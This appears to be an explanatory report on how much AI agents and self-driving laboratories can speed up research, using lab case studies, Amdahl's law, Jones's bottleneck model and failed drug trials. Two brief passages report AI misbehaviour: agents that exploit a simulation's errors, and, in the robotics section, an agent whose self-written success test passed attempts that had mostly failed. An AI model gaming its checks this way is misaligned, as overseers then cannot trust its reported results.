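Aptamers are short strands of DNA that fold up and stick to a chosen target. Researchers traditionally find them by starting with at least ten trillion random strands and keeping the ones that bind. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026), AI agents instead designed about 1,000 strands for each round, and laboratory tests measured how they performed. Many of the designs bound indiscriminately, but this became clear only when the tests included several targets. The agents then traced the problem to particular sequence patterns in the raw data and switched to other families of structures, which restored the selectivity.

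*Discovery Foundation Models* (2026) reports a similar cycle for peptides, short chains of amino acids, which can serve as drugs. A system called GALILEO proposed the peptides and planned the tests, robots did the first screening, and researchers followed up with hands-on experiments. One line of work selectively blocked the electrical current through a particular type of channel in cell membranes. The tests went as far as organoids, miniature tissues grown in the laboratory, which is still far from testing in patients.

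*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for research, counts only nine that go through the whole research cycle rather than automating single stages. In seven of them, a mechanical or computer-run check judges the results. Only one, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, has outside confirmation from physical experiments. The survey's strict standard leaves out much useful work, but the count suggests that full automation has so far depended on checks that take little time or effort.

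### How a self-driving laboratory works

A self-driving laboratory is meant to speed up physical testing. Software chooses the experiments, robots run them, and the results guide the next choice. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward self-driving laboratory 2.0 for chemistry and materials discovery* that early versions showed this could work, but had limited scope, connected poorly with other systems and relied on rules of thumb supplied by people.

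OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks built a larger one to make cell-free protein synthesis cheaper. This method produces proteins without living cells. Researchers mix DNA that encodes the protein with the contents of broken-open bacteria, then add salts, sources of energy and many other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so it is hard to find the best recipe by reasoning alone. Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe how the system worked:

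1. OpenAI's model GPT‑5 designed recipes for a plastic plate with 384 tiny wells. Each plate held 78 recipes, with four copies of each, plus controls.
2. A program rejected designs that broke the experiment's rules or that the robots could not carry out.
3. Other software turned the remaining designs into instructions, and robots dispensed the ingredients.
4. The plates usually stood at 30 °C for 20 hours while the mixtures made protein.
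5. An instrument measured how brightly each well glowed. The test protein is fluorescent, so a brighter well contained more of it.
6. GPT‑5 received the measurements, wrote notes on what seemed to work and designed the next plates.

The project ran six rounds in six months and tested more than 36,000 recipes on 580 plates. The cheapest recipe made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698. Protein per litre rose by 27%.

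People did more of the work than the word "autonomous" implies. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robots' protocols, prepared and loaded the ingredients, and bought extra ones that GPT‑5 had suggested. Halfway through, they switched to a different DNA design and improved how they prepared the bacterial extract. At about the same time, GPT‑5 gained access to the internet, data-analysis tools and the paper that held the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but so much had changed at once that it is impossible to say how much of the gain came from GPT‑5's reasoning.

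Biological feedback can also be noisy. In some early plates, the yields of identical mixtures had a typical spread of more than 40% of their average, so a recipe that was 10% better would have been hard to spot. Staff changed several ingredient solutions so that the machines could dispense them more accurately, and the typical spread fell to 17%. GPT‑5 had pointed out the variation in its notes, but people had to test the new solutions by hand.

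It is also unclear how widely the recipes will work. When the team tried one of the best on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory gel showed six of them and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) states that the savings so far apply to one protein and one production system.

### Predicted crystals and the A-Lab

Success is easy to measure in cell-free synthesis, because the well glows when the reaction works. Materials scientists often have a harder job, because they must first identify what they have made.

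In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its AI system GNoME had predicted up to 2.2 million new stable inorganic crystals. The main database of known ones has about 200,000 entries. That month, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, working with Google DeepMind researchers, published results from the A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory for making predicted materials. Its robots mixed powders, heated them and recorded how the product scattered x-rays, which depends on how its atoms are arranged. An algorithm used the x-ray pattern to judge whether the synthesis had worked, and changed the recipe if it hadn't. According to Chemistry World, the team originally claimed that in 17 days, at 21 experiments a day, the laboratory had made 41 new compounds out of 58 attempted.

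Chemists at Princeton and University College London then checked each product and concluded that none was new (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*). Part of the problem was the x-ray analysis. A mixture of two known compounds can produce a pattern that resembles the one expected from a new compound, so researchers who find a good match with the target also have to rule out the known materials that might have formed instead. Leeman and colleagues found that the A-Lab's analysis had often failed to do this.

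Leeman and colleagues also found that the computer models wrongly gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal. In real crystals, two elements often share the same positions at random, and chemists already knew many of these disordered versions. They judged that two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered materials, and they saw similar problems in the small part of GNoME's database that they examined. The automated x-ray analysis was therefore weak at detecting disorder, which was what most needed checking in the predictions.

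Gerbrand Ceder, who runs the A-Lab, soon conceded part of the criticism. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* quotes him as saying that a person could do a "higher-quality" analysis of the x-ray data. He added that the paper was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

The formal correction came in January 2026, according to Helix (2026), a Northwestern University magazine. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues wrote that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They had also checked the x-ray patterns by hand, which confirmed the platform's conclusion for 36 of 40 reported successes and left four uncertain. They removed another compound from the discussion because it had been in the training data by mistake.

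The correction withdraws the claim that the materials were new to science but maintains that most were correctly identified. Leeman and colleagues had thought most of the identifications were wrong. Reviewers assessed the new analysis, which makes it more credible. Even so, a laboratory that usually makes the compound it aims for is a much smaller achievement than one that discovers dozens of materials in under three weeks. The robots worked for 17 days, but correcting the account of what they had made took more than two years and a good deal of expert labour.

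The number of predictions is a separate problem. The A-Lab's 2023 run attempted 58 targets in 17 days, and at that pace one such laboratory would need almost 1,800 years to attempt all 2.2 million of GNoME's crystals. Researchers have to choose which ones are worth making, and will probably never attempt most of them.

Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* (2026) reports that the A-Lab, which is still in use, works through experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. It still stops when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from home. Ceder's team is installing a furnace that will let them observe a reaction as it happens. At present they know only what went into the furnace and what came out. The new furnace should let them learn more from each experiment, even if the heating takes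 as long as before.

### Which delays can more equipment remove?

Much of the delay in laboratory science has little to do with the thing under study. In the Ginkgo project, six 20-hour incubations add up to five days, but the work took six months. Some rounds had far too many plates to run at once, and the rest of the time went on tasks such as preparing ingredients, fixing the process and finding new supplies. The last three rounds took only two months. When the laboratory was busy, some plates stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours because the machines weren't free, a delay that more machines would have prevented.

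Robots can also work at night and handle far more samples than people can. A system at the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, mostly by photographing cells under different treatments. But a Ginkgo system that opened at a US national laboratory in December 2025 cost $47 million. Smith and colleagues found that ingredients and disposable supplies, not staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in an autonomous laboratory. The total cost therefore keeps rising with the number of experiments, even if each one needs little human labour.

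A new instrument sometimes makes a slow or expensive test faster or cheaper. The price of sequencing a complete human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, and biologists now routinely do it, though it was once a vast project. More capable AI might help invent other such instruments, which would help a field more than extra copies of existing ones.

Other experiments are slow because the process they measure is slow. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a crop that an AI system has designed to survive drought. Software can already predict which genes look promising, but a proper test means growing the plants in several climates for one or more seasons. Breeders with a hundred fields could test a hundred varieties at once, but each test would still take at least a season. Studies of ageing and wear have the same problem. Engineers can run a battery hot to wear it out sooner,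 but they still have to show that the quick test predicts how it will behave after ten years of normal use.

Battery research also raises a safety problem, because some of the compounds an AI system might propose are toxic or could explode. Somebody has to decide which ones a robot may try. Climate experiments face a stricter limit, since there is only one planet and a mistake might be irreversible.

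In particle physics, the slow step is often building the instrument. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, and physicists detected it in 2012 with the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the French-Swiss border. Faster reasoning in 1964 would not have produced the collider. Such machines take years to build and are expensive to run, and many research groups compete to use them. If AI systems produced a thousand plausible theories of new particles, physicists could test only the few that existing machines can reach. AI might shorten the design work or help extract more from the data, but people would still have to dig the tunnels and make the magnets.

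Simulations can remove weak ideas before anyone pays for an experiment. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using them this way but not to replace experiments, because AI agents are good at finding solutions that exploit a simulation's errors and would fail in reality.

### Robots that learn from their own practice

Better robots could take over some of the loading, repairing and adjusting that people still do in automated laboratories. If robots could improve themselves as quickly as software agents do, the delays from this manual work might shrink fast. But Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on self-improving robots in *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* and found several obstacles that software doesn't face.

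An AI agent that rewrites its own code can test the new version and go back to the old one if the new one is worse. A robot learning to grasp a cup has to make each attempt in real time, and then a person or another routine has to put the cup back. The gripper wears and the sensors drift out of adjustment, so conditions change slightly from one attempt to the next. Restoring the old software does not repair a broken cup or gripper, so the robot needs safety limits before it starts to practise.

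Researchers have reduced some of this time and labor. One robot system learned to do most of its own resets and needed only occasional help. Another reused what it had learned on earlier tasks and cut the training time for later ones by 31% to 68.5%.

Adding robots also speeds up learning, but not in proportion to their number. In a system called ENPIRE, AI agents run experiments on robots and use the results to revise the robots' training software. Going from one robot to eight, each with its own agent, cut the time needed to learn to push a block into position from about five hours to two, and the time needed to learn to insert a pin from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Learning was therefore only about two and a half times as fast with eight times as many robots. Each robot also spent more of its time idle, and the agents used computing power at a rate that grew faster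 than the number of robots.

Automatic checking can go wrong for robots much as it did at the A-Lab. In one simulated experiment, an AI agent wrote and saved its own test of whether an attempt had succeeded. The test passed 699 later attempts, 91% of which had actually failed. That run ended with a success rate of 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two similar runs without the faulty test. On a physical robot, such errors would also use up practice time and wear out parts.

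Sometimes the AI is slower than the physical work it controls. Luo and colleagues describe an evaluation of GPT‑6 Astra as a robot controller. In simulation, the model needed an average of 55 minutes of computation for tasks that allowed between 8 and 76 seconds of movement. On a real humanoid robot, computation took up about 90% of each run, and one object-handling trial lasted more than an hour. Faster models should remove much of this delay. On other robots, overheating motors and protective stops ended trials early, and those problems need better hardware.

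None of the physical studies in the review has yet isolated a gain from recursive self-improvement. Luo and colleagues use that term for a system becoming better at improving itself because of what it learned from earlier repairs. They propose a test that compares versions of a system with and without that knowledge, by training robots with the methods each version produces. Even a small test would take about 1,200 practice attempts on real hardware, not counting resets, final evaluations or repeats with other kinds of failure. Researchers have already run similar comparisons on coding agents, where a computer can easily judge each new version.

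## If some steps stay slow, how much can the whole speed up?

Most research combines steps that AI can speed up with steps that it can't, such as waiting for a crop to grow. Amdahl's law, which comes from computer design, is the basic rule for working out how much the whole speeds up. In the 1960s, some engineers wanted to build faster computers by joining many processors. Gene Amdahl argued in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* (1967) that this would help less than they hoped. About 40% of the instructions computers carried out were housekeeping, such as managing data, and this work seemed to need doing in sequence. Amdahl calculated that even if engineers cut the housekeeping by half or more, it alone would limit the computer to five to seven times its old speed.

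Engineers now write Amdahl's law as a formula. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the total time goes on steps that become *k* times as fast, while the other steps take as long as before. Then:

*speed-up of the whole = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ k)*

However large *k* becomes, the speed-up can't exceed 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman applies the rule to an ordinary research project. If reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take up 5% of the time, doing both a hundred times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

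### Amdahl's law applied to a drug

Suppose a new drug takes four years to reach its first test in a person, the low end of the rough range of four to seven years. Suppose it then takes 8.3 years to reach approval, the median that Brown and colleagues found. The whole path takes 12.3 years. If AI made all the early work ten times as fast, the whole path would take 8.7 years, making it 1.4 times as fast. If the early work took no time at all, the path would take 8.3 years, which is about 1.5 times as fast and less than five months shorter than with the tenfold speed-up.

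Halving the length of the trials alone would save as much time as removing the early work. Doing both would make the path three times as fast.

Companies have so far saved less than the limit allows. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the AI drug company Insilico took 12 to 18 months to get from the start of a project to a compound ready for preclinical testing, a step that typically takes two and a half to four years. Saving about two years would make the 12.3-year path 1.2 times as fast.

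The limit also depends on the starting point used to measure development time. *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* followed nine drugs from the company's first financing. The median time to approval was 13.5 years, and the median time from the first trial to approval was 7.9 years. Removing all the time before the trials would make that path 1.7 times as fast. McNamee and colleagues measured from the growth of research on the drug's target. By that measure, the trials take only about eight of 36 years, so the limit is 4.5 times as fast. But the early decades presumably included much laboratory biology, and even a very capable AI could not reduce the time it takes to zero.

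### How Jones's model works

Amdahl's law assumes that a project keeps the same steps and that nobody moves money between them. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, built a model in which a laboratory can shift its budget as AI improves. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, asks how much progress a research field makes for each dollar it spends. He uses the model to put numbers on what Dario Amodei has called the "marginal returns to intelligence". The answer depends on three things:

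- the share of research tasks that machines do
- how productive the machines are at those tasks, for their cost
- how strongly the weakest tasks hold back the rest, which Jones represents with the Greek letter θ (theta)

The value of θ decides what kind of average turns the output of the separate tasks into overall progress:

*progress is proportional to (average of each task's output^θ)^(1/θ)*

When θ is 1, this is the ordinary arithmetic average, and a very good result on one task makes up for a poor result on another. When θ is −1, it is the harmonic average, which is the number of values divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The harmonic average of 1 and 100 is 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/100), or 1.98. The table shows what happens to a project with two equally important tasks when one stays at its present level of 1 and the other improves.

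| Output of the improving task | Arithmetic (θ = 1) | Geometric (θ = 0) | Harmonic (θ = −1) | Minimum (θ = −∞) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 | 1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 | 1 |

In a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Jones gave the example of a rocket with a thousand excellent parts and no engine. It does not fly, so its performance is far below the arithmetic average of its parts. He thinks research is usually closer to a harmonic average. AI might become superb at suggesting ideas while experiments continue at much the same pace.

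### What unlimited intelligence would buy

In several cases, Jones sets θ to −1 and the machines' share of research spending to one-third. That share comes from American and international statistics, in which wages make up about two-thirds of the cost of research. It overstates spending on machines, because the remaining third also includes buildings and materials.

With a harmonic average, each task adds drag to the project, much as each step adds time in Amdahl's law. If the laboratory divides its budget optimally, each task's share of the drag equals its share of the money. Machine tasks get a third of the money, so they cause a third of the drag, and human tasks cause the other two-thirds.

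If machines became infinitely productive at everything they already do, their third of the drag would disappear and progress would be 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory would also no longer have to spend a third of its budget on them, so it could put 1.5 times as much money into the human tasks. That would speed up progress by another factor of 1.5, for a total of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Most of that gain would come from the first tenfold improvement in machines. By the same formula, machines ten times as productive as today's would make progress 1.7 times as fast, and machines a hundred times as productive would make it 2.04 times as fast.

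The other cases follow the same rule. When AI is infinitely good at the tasks it does, the limit is:

*limit on progress = 1 ÷ (share of today's spending that goes on the remaining tasks)²*

- If AI does only half of the machine tasks, and microscopes, centrifuges and other equipment do the rest as well as before, the remaining tasks account for five-sixths of spending. The limit is 1.44.
- If AI does all the machine tasks and takes over 25% of the human ones, the remaining tasks account for half of spending. The limit is 4.
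- If AI does all the machine tasks and takes over 90% of the human ones, the remaining tasks account for one-fifteenth of spending. The limit is 225.

Jones defines "transformative" AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly the change that the industrial revolution made to economic growth. For a tenfold speed-up, the tasks left to people can account for no more than about 32% of present spending. People's tasks now account for 67%, so AI has to take over slightly more than half of them, however intelligent it is. The more tasks it takes over beyond that point, the less it has to raise machines' productivity. If machines do half of all research tasks today, Jones calculates, an AI that took over 60% of the human tasks would have to make machines about a hundred times as productive as now to speed up progress tenfold, while one that took over 80% would have to make them only about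 ten times as productive.

Having machines take over human tasks is not enough by itself for a large speed-up, either. In the same example, machines that did every human task but were no more productive than today's machines would speed up progress by only 2.25 times. If they were barely cheaper than the people they replaced, progress would hardly change.

The limit of 225 also assumes that physical equipment never slows the work, which makes it a poor guide to laboratory science. Jones notes that telescopes, centrifuges and similar machines would make such multiples harder to reach, and his formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose that AI takes over 90% of the human tasks, but half of the machine tasks depend on equipment that does not improve. That equipment accounts for a sixth of present spending, and the remaining human tasks account for a fifteenth. The limit then drops from 225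 to about 18, and a tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least 78% of the human tasks instead of about half.

All these limits are sensitive to θ. The next table shows the limits that Jones's formula gives for bottlenecks weaker (θ = −1/2) and stronger (θ = −2) than those in his main cases.

| AI with unlimited ability | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does half of the machine tasks | 1.7 | 1.44 | 1.3 |
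| Does all the machine tasks | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 |
| Also takes over 25% of human tasks | 8 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Also takes over 90% of human tasks | 3,375 | 225 | 58 |
| Share of human tasks it must take over for a tenfold gain | 30% | 53% | 68% |

θ makes only a modest difference when AI takes over few human tasks, but when AI takes over nearly all of them, the limit ranges from 58 to more than 3,000 depending on θ. In that case, small errors in θ make any precise forecast too unreliable to be useful.

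Even the small multiples in the table would matter over a lifetime or two. Productivity growth in the United States has averaged about 1.8% a year since the industrial revolution. Jones calculates that if AI raised it to 2.6%, 1.44 times the historical rate, living standards after 150 years would be about 50 times today's.

His multiples describe the immediate effect, though. The later effect is smaller wherever discoveries get harder as a field advances.

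### Which fields would gain most?

Jones expects extremely capable AI to greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics and software design, but to speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly, because those two fields depend on experiments. He does not calculate a limit for any of these fields, because nobody has yet measured the three quantities the calculation needs.

The nine drug companies in *Research and development investments for biologics independently developed by US biotechnology startups* raised an average of 24% of their capital before their first trial. If they also spent 24% of their money before the trials, and AI reduced the cost of that work to nothing, the remaining 76% would limit progress per dollar to 1 ÷ 0.76², or 1.7 times the present rate. This estimate is rough, because companies often raise money before they need it, and these nine all succeeded.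 It also leaves out any improvement in how often drugs pass their trials, which could matter more than the cost of finding them.

Jones suggests measuring the quantities with tests of AI on real research. PaperBench, a test from 2025, split the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small tasks that evaluators could grade separately. The best AI at the time could replicate 21% of the work. Researchers could use such results to estimate the share of tasks that AI can do, and then vary the quality of the work on each task to estimate θ. The scoring method also matters, because an AI that is right 98% of the time would do very well in an exam, but the remaining 2% of errors could ruin a research project.

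Large goals such as longer life face further bottlenecks. A person depends on many organs, and the failure of any one can be fatal. Much faster progress against cancer would therefore extend life by less than one might expect if progress against heart disease and dementia stayed slow. Jones calls this "double averaging down" because slow tasks hold back each field, and slow fields hold back the overall result.

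### Does θ = −1 apply to AI?

The estimate comes from a 2019 study of human teams in hundreds of fields of science and invention. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones used the differences between team members to work out how individual contributions combine. They found that θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. Jones argues that the same method would apply to machines, but the study did not vary what machines could do.

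If a weak co-author holds back a strong one, that is a reason to expect some kind of bottleneck in research. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when AI makes one contribution a million times better, because no human team contains differences that large. People also can't easily take over one another's jobs, whereas an AI system might take over a whole series of tasks. The sign of θ is therefore better supported than its exact value.

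Evidence from earlier machines also points to strong bottlenecks. Jones writes that inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis would take an economist a lifetime by hand and takes a computer a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. In his 2026 talk, he made the same point about the whole economy. Over five decades, the computing that a dollar buys rose by a factor of about 10^17, while overall productivity roughly tripled. These comparisons show that speeding up one important task does not speed up everything equally. They are less useful for measuring θ, because nobody knows how slowly economics or productivity would have advanced without computers.

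Particle physics is another example. According to Jones, the economist Bronwyn Hall examines in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development"* (2025) how computers transformed some of the field's most important tasks while people continued to do a large share of the others. New tools can also create work for people. A detector that records far more collisions, for example, gives physicists far more data to interpret. If AI has this effect, the share of tasks that people do will fall more slowly than a list of today's tasks suggests.

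Stanford economists Charles Jones (no relation to the model above) and Christopher Tonetti assume even stronger bottlenecks for the economy as a whole. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), they use a value equivalent to a θ of about −2.3, based mainly on studies of how easily businesses replace workers with machines. They also point out that computers' share of American business income rose to 4.3% in the dot-com boom and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. One would expect this if cheap computing mostly raises the value of whatever is still scarce.

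Their history of automation supports Benjamin Jones's emphasis on the share of tasks. They estimate that if machines had improved at the same rate but never taken over new tasks, American business productivity would have grown 87% less between 1950 and 2023. The estimate is preliminary and relies on an AI research tool's judgement of which tasks businesses had automated by each date, a method the two economists call "heroic".

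#### What if AI changes the tasks?

Past data may be a poor guide if people aim AI at the bottlenecks. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, makes this objection to Jones and Tonetti, whose model spreads new ideas evenly across all tasks. In practice, a company can gain most from a better method at the slowest tasks. Coey adds that AI may make people more productive at the tasks they keep. That would also raise the limit in Benjamin Jones's model, which holds people's productivity fixed. If AI doubled what researchers achieved at each remaining task, the limit would rise from 2.25 to 4.5.

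A new method can also replace a slow one while the task stays the same. Jones and Tonetti give the example of preparing soil, which farmers once did by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. In drug research, the lasting task is to find out whether a compound harms the liver, and testing it in rats is one way to do that. If AI helped researchers find a much quicker test that was just as reliable, the bottleneck would shrink. Whether such a test exists depends on biology and can't be determined from θ.

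In 1967, Amdahl wrote that it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome the remaining bottlenecks, because "if it were easy they would not have been left as bottlenecks." But he similarly conceded that they had overcome each earlier one.

#### What if robots do the physical work?

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), another reply to Charles Jones, argues that the strength of bottlenecks will stop mattering once the slow tasks no longer need people. It predicts robots that do general work as well as a typical person by around the end of this decade, and economic growth of at least 30% a year by 2040.

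In Benjamin Jones's terms, such robots would take over most of the remaining human tasks, which would raise the limit from 2.25 towards 225. The objection is therefore strong wherever a shortage of skilled workers causes the delay, as it often does in laboratories. But a robot that tends cell cultures does not make the cells divide faster, and one that gives patients their pills does not shorten a five-year study. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* itself predicts that bottlenecks such as energy will continue after 2030. The strength of bottlenecks would still matter, but the bottlenecks would be equipment, energy and natural processes.

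### Elapsed time and output per year

Jones's model leaves out elapsed time, which is how long one project takes from start to finish. A laboratory that saves money on computing can spend it on more trials, which raises its output per year, the number of projects that finish each year. In the model, this counts as faster progress. But ten trials of a five-year treatment, run at the same time, still take five years.

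The same distinction helped answer Amdahl. John Gustafson's 1988 paper *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* reported results from a 1,024-processor computer at Sandia National Laboratories. In three physics programs, between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work had to run in sequence. For a problem of fixed size, Amdahl's formula would limit such programs to roughly 110 to 200 times the speed of one processor. Sandia reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 times.

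Amdahl's formula was still correct, but Sandia had given the larger computer a larger problem. Gustafson observed that people with a more powerful computer usually use it to get a more detailed answer in the same time, rather than the same answer sooner. As the problem grows, the sequential part stays about the same size, so it becomes a smaller share of the work. Gustafson measured the speed-up against the time a single processor would have needed for the larger problem.

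A drug company can use better AI in much the same way, to develop more or better drugs without finishing any of them sooner. K. Z. Szalay, in an essay for the OECD, expects the main gain to be better drugs, which would still need clinical trials but would fail them less often.

About 8% of the drugs that enter human trials now reach approval. If AI raised that to 40%, every 100 trial programmes would produce 40 approved drugs instead of 8, even if no trial became shorter. This fivefold gain is far larger than the 1.5-fold gain from removing all the work before the trials.

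The reason is that the times taken by each step add up, while their chances of success multiply. A drug has to pass every phase, so doubling the pass rate of any one phase doubles the number of approvals, if the other rates stay the same. *AI, Innovation, and Economic Growth* (Oettl, 2026) similarly models research productivity in general as the product of four stages: choosing questions, having ideas, designing solutions and testing them. In that model, a tenfold improvement in any stage makes the whole ten times as productive, whereas in Amdahl's law it may save very little time. Amdahl's law suits time spent waiting, while Oettl's model suits the quality of ideas, because a better idea makes every later test more likely to succeed.

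Higher success rates take years to show up as approvals. Suppose that 100 drugs enter trials each year, that every successful drug takes 8.3 years, and that drugs entering trials from today have a 40% chance of approval instead of 8%. Approvals stay at 8 a year until the better drugs finish their trials, and then jump to 40. After ten years, the total is about 134 approvals instead of 80, or 1.7 times as many. After twenty years, it is about 534 instead of 160, or 3.3 times as many.

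The trials could also become harder to staff and fill with patients. At Norstella's pass rates, about 13 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase 1 now reach Phase 3, where trials are largest. For 40 of those 100 to win approval, at least 40 would have to reach Phase 3, so there would be at least three times as many Phase 3 trials. Each approved drug would cost less because companies would spend less on failed drugs, but hospitals would need to find many more patients each year.

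#### When one generation must learn from the last

The fivefold gain also requires that drug developers can pursue all their good ideas at once. Sometimes they can't, because the next idea depends on what the last trial showed. Researchers may have to test a drug in patients to learn that blocking its target works but causes a particular side effect. They can then design a second drug to avoid that effect, and its trials may show which patients need a third.

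Suppose a good treatment takes three such generations, and ten companies try to produce each one. If each attempt has an independent 8% chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 57%, so each generation needs about 1.8 rounds of trials on average. If the success rate rises to 40%, the chance that at least one works is more than 99%, and one round is nearly always enough. The success rate is five times as high, but the treatment arrives only about 1.8 times as fast, because three rounds of trials still have to follow one another.

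Developing successive generations of a drug would take less time if researchers learned from early trial results. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives average stage times that add up to 10.5 years from the start of Phase 1 to approval. If each generation had to wait for the previous one to be approved, three generations would take more than 31 years, even if AI designed each new drug instantly. If Phase 2 shows researchers what they need to change, they can start testing the next drug after 5.9 years, and three generations would take about 22 years.

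## Why do drugs that look right on a computer still have to be tested in people?

Better molecular design alone may not make more drugs succeed in trials. Drugs fail mainly because they cause unexpected harm or don't help patients, according to *Precision Medicine Through Network Language*. Most of the drugs that fail had looked promising in cells and animals.

A drug can act on its target exactly as intended and still fail, because the target may have other roles in the body. In *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications*, Tsepilov, Suveges and colleagues (2026) linked 8,285 genes to diseases, and 64% of those genes affected more than one. One variant of the gene *APOE* raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but lowers the risk of macular degeneration, which damages eyesight. A drug that copied the variant's effect on the eye might harm the brain.

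The drug may also act on molecules other than its target. Jack Scannell, a former investment analyst who studies the productivity of drug research, says in Lubroth's *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that more and better tests tend to show the same drug binding to more things. Patients differ in their genes, their other illnesses and the medicines they already take, so a dose that is safe for one may poison another. Researchers can also be wrong about what causes the disease, in which case the drug won't work even if it acts on its target exactly as intended.

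### Irregular heartbeats and the CAST trial

In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors whose hearts often produced extra beats were more likely to die suddenly. Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats. Nobody knew whether they also prevented deaths, as *Preliminary report* (1989) acknowledged, though it seemed reasonable to expect that they would. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this.

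The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) followed an encouraging pilot study, according to Veeva's copy of the trial's registry entry. The full trial began in June 1987 at 27 centres, with plans to include 4,400 patients. Researchers first gave each patient a drug to see whether it suppressed the extra beats, then randomly gave the patients who responded either an active drug or a placebo. In April 1989 the researchers stopped both drugs because too many patients taking them were dying.

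The table takes the causes of death from *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* (1991) and the totals from NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* (1991). The figures cover an average of ten months of follow-up.

| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
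| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The trial included only patients whose extra heartbeats a drug could suppress, so the drugs had their intended effect. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not make the patients safer. Non-fatal problems, such as fainting and further heart attacks, were equally common in both groups, so tracking them would not have revealed the harm. Even after the trial, the researchers could not say how the drugs had killed people.

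Earlier drug company records on more than 3,000 patients who had taken the two drugs contained no sign of the danger either, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990). Heart patients sometimes die suddenly whatever they take, so without a placebo group it is hard to tell whether the drug or the disease caused a death.

### Torcetrapib and cholesterol

The case for the drug torcetrapib rested on a well-understood target, a protein called CETP. Blood carries cholesterol in several kinds of particle. High levels of one kind, LDL, raise the risk of heart disease, while people with high levels of another kind, HDL, tend to have less heart disease. CETP moves cholesterol from HDL to other particles. Torcetrapib blocks CETP and so raises HDL, which in theory should prevent heart attacks, as NEJM Journal Watch explained.

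The ILLUMINATE trial tested the theory in 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. All of them took atorvastatin, a standard drug that lowers LDL, and one group also took torcetrapib. After a year, HDL in the torcetrapib group had risen by 72% and LDL had fallen by 25%, both in the direction doctors wanted. But people taking torcetrapib had a 25% higher risk of heart attacks and other major cardiovascular events, and a 58% higher risk of death. The investigators had planned to follow patients for an average of four and a half years but stopped after a median of 550 days, NEJM Journal Watch reported.

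Torcetrapib also raised blood pressure slightly, a possible explanation, but the patients whose blood pressure rose most were less likely to die than those whose blood pressure rose less, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). Another possible explanation was aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body hold on to salt and lose potassium. Torcetrapib raised aldosterone levels, and patients whose potassium fell more than usual were more likely to die. The investigators looked for that pattern only after the trial, so it is weak evidence. They concluded that the drug had affected something other than its target, but could not rule out that blocking CETP was itself harmful.

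That distinction matters for designing the next drug. If torcetrapib did harm through some effect other than blocking CETP, chemists could try to make a CETP blocker without that effect. If blocking CETP was itself harmful, the new drug would be just as bad. A trial of 15,000 people showed that torcetrapib was dangerous, but not which explanation was right.

### Fialuridine and the liver

Fialuridine was an experimental drug for chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection of the liver. It resembles a building block of DNA, and drugs of this type disrupt the copying of viral genes. The Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995) explains that patients in a trial at the US National Institutes of Health were to take it for six months, in the hope of prolonging a temporary benefit. The drug's toxicity proved fatal in that trial. Animal studies had not predicted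 this toxicity, according to MDWiki, a medical encyclopedia.

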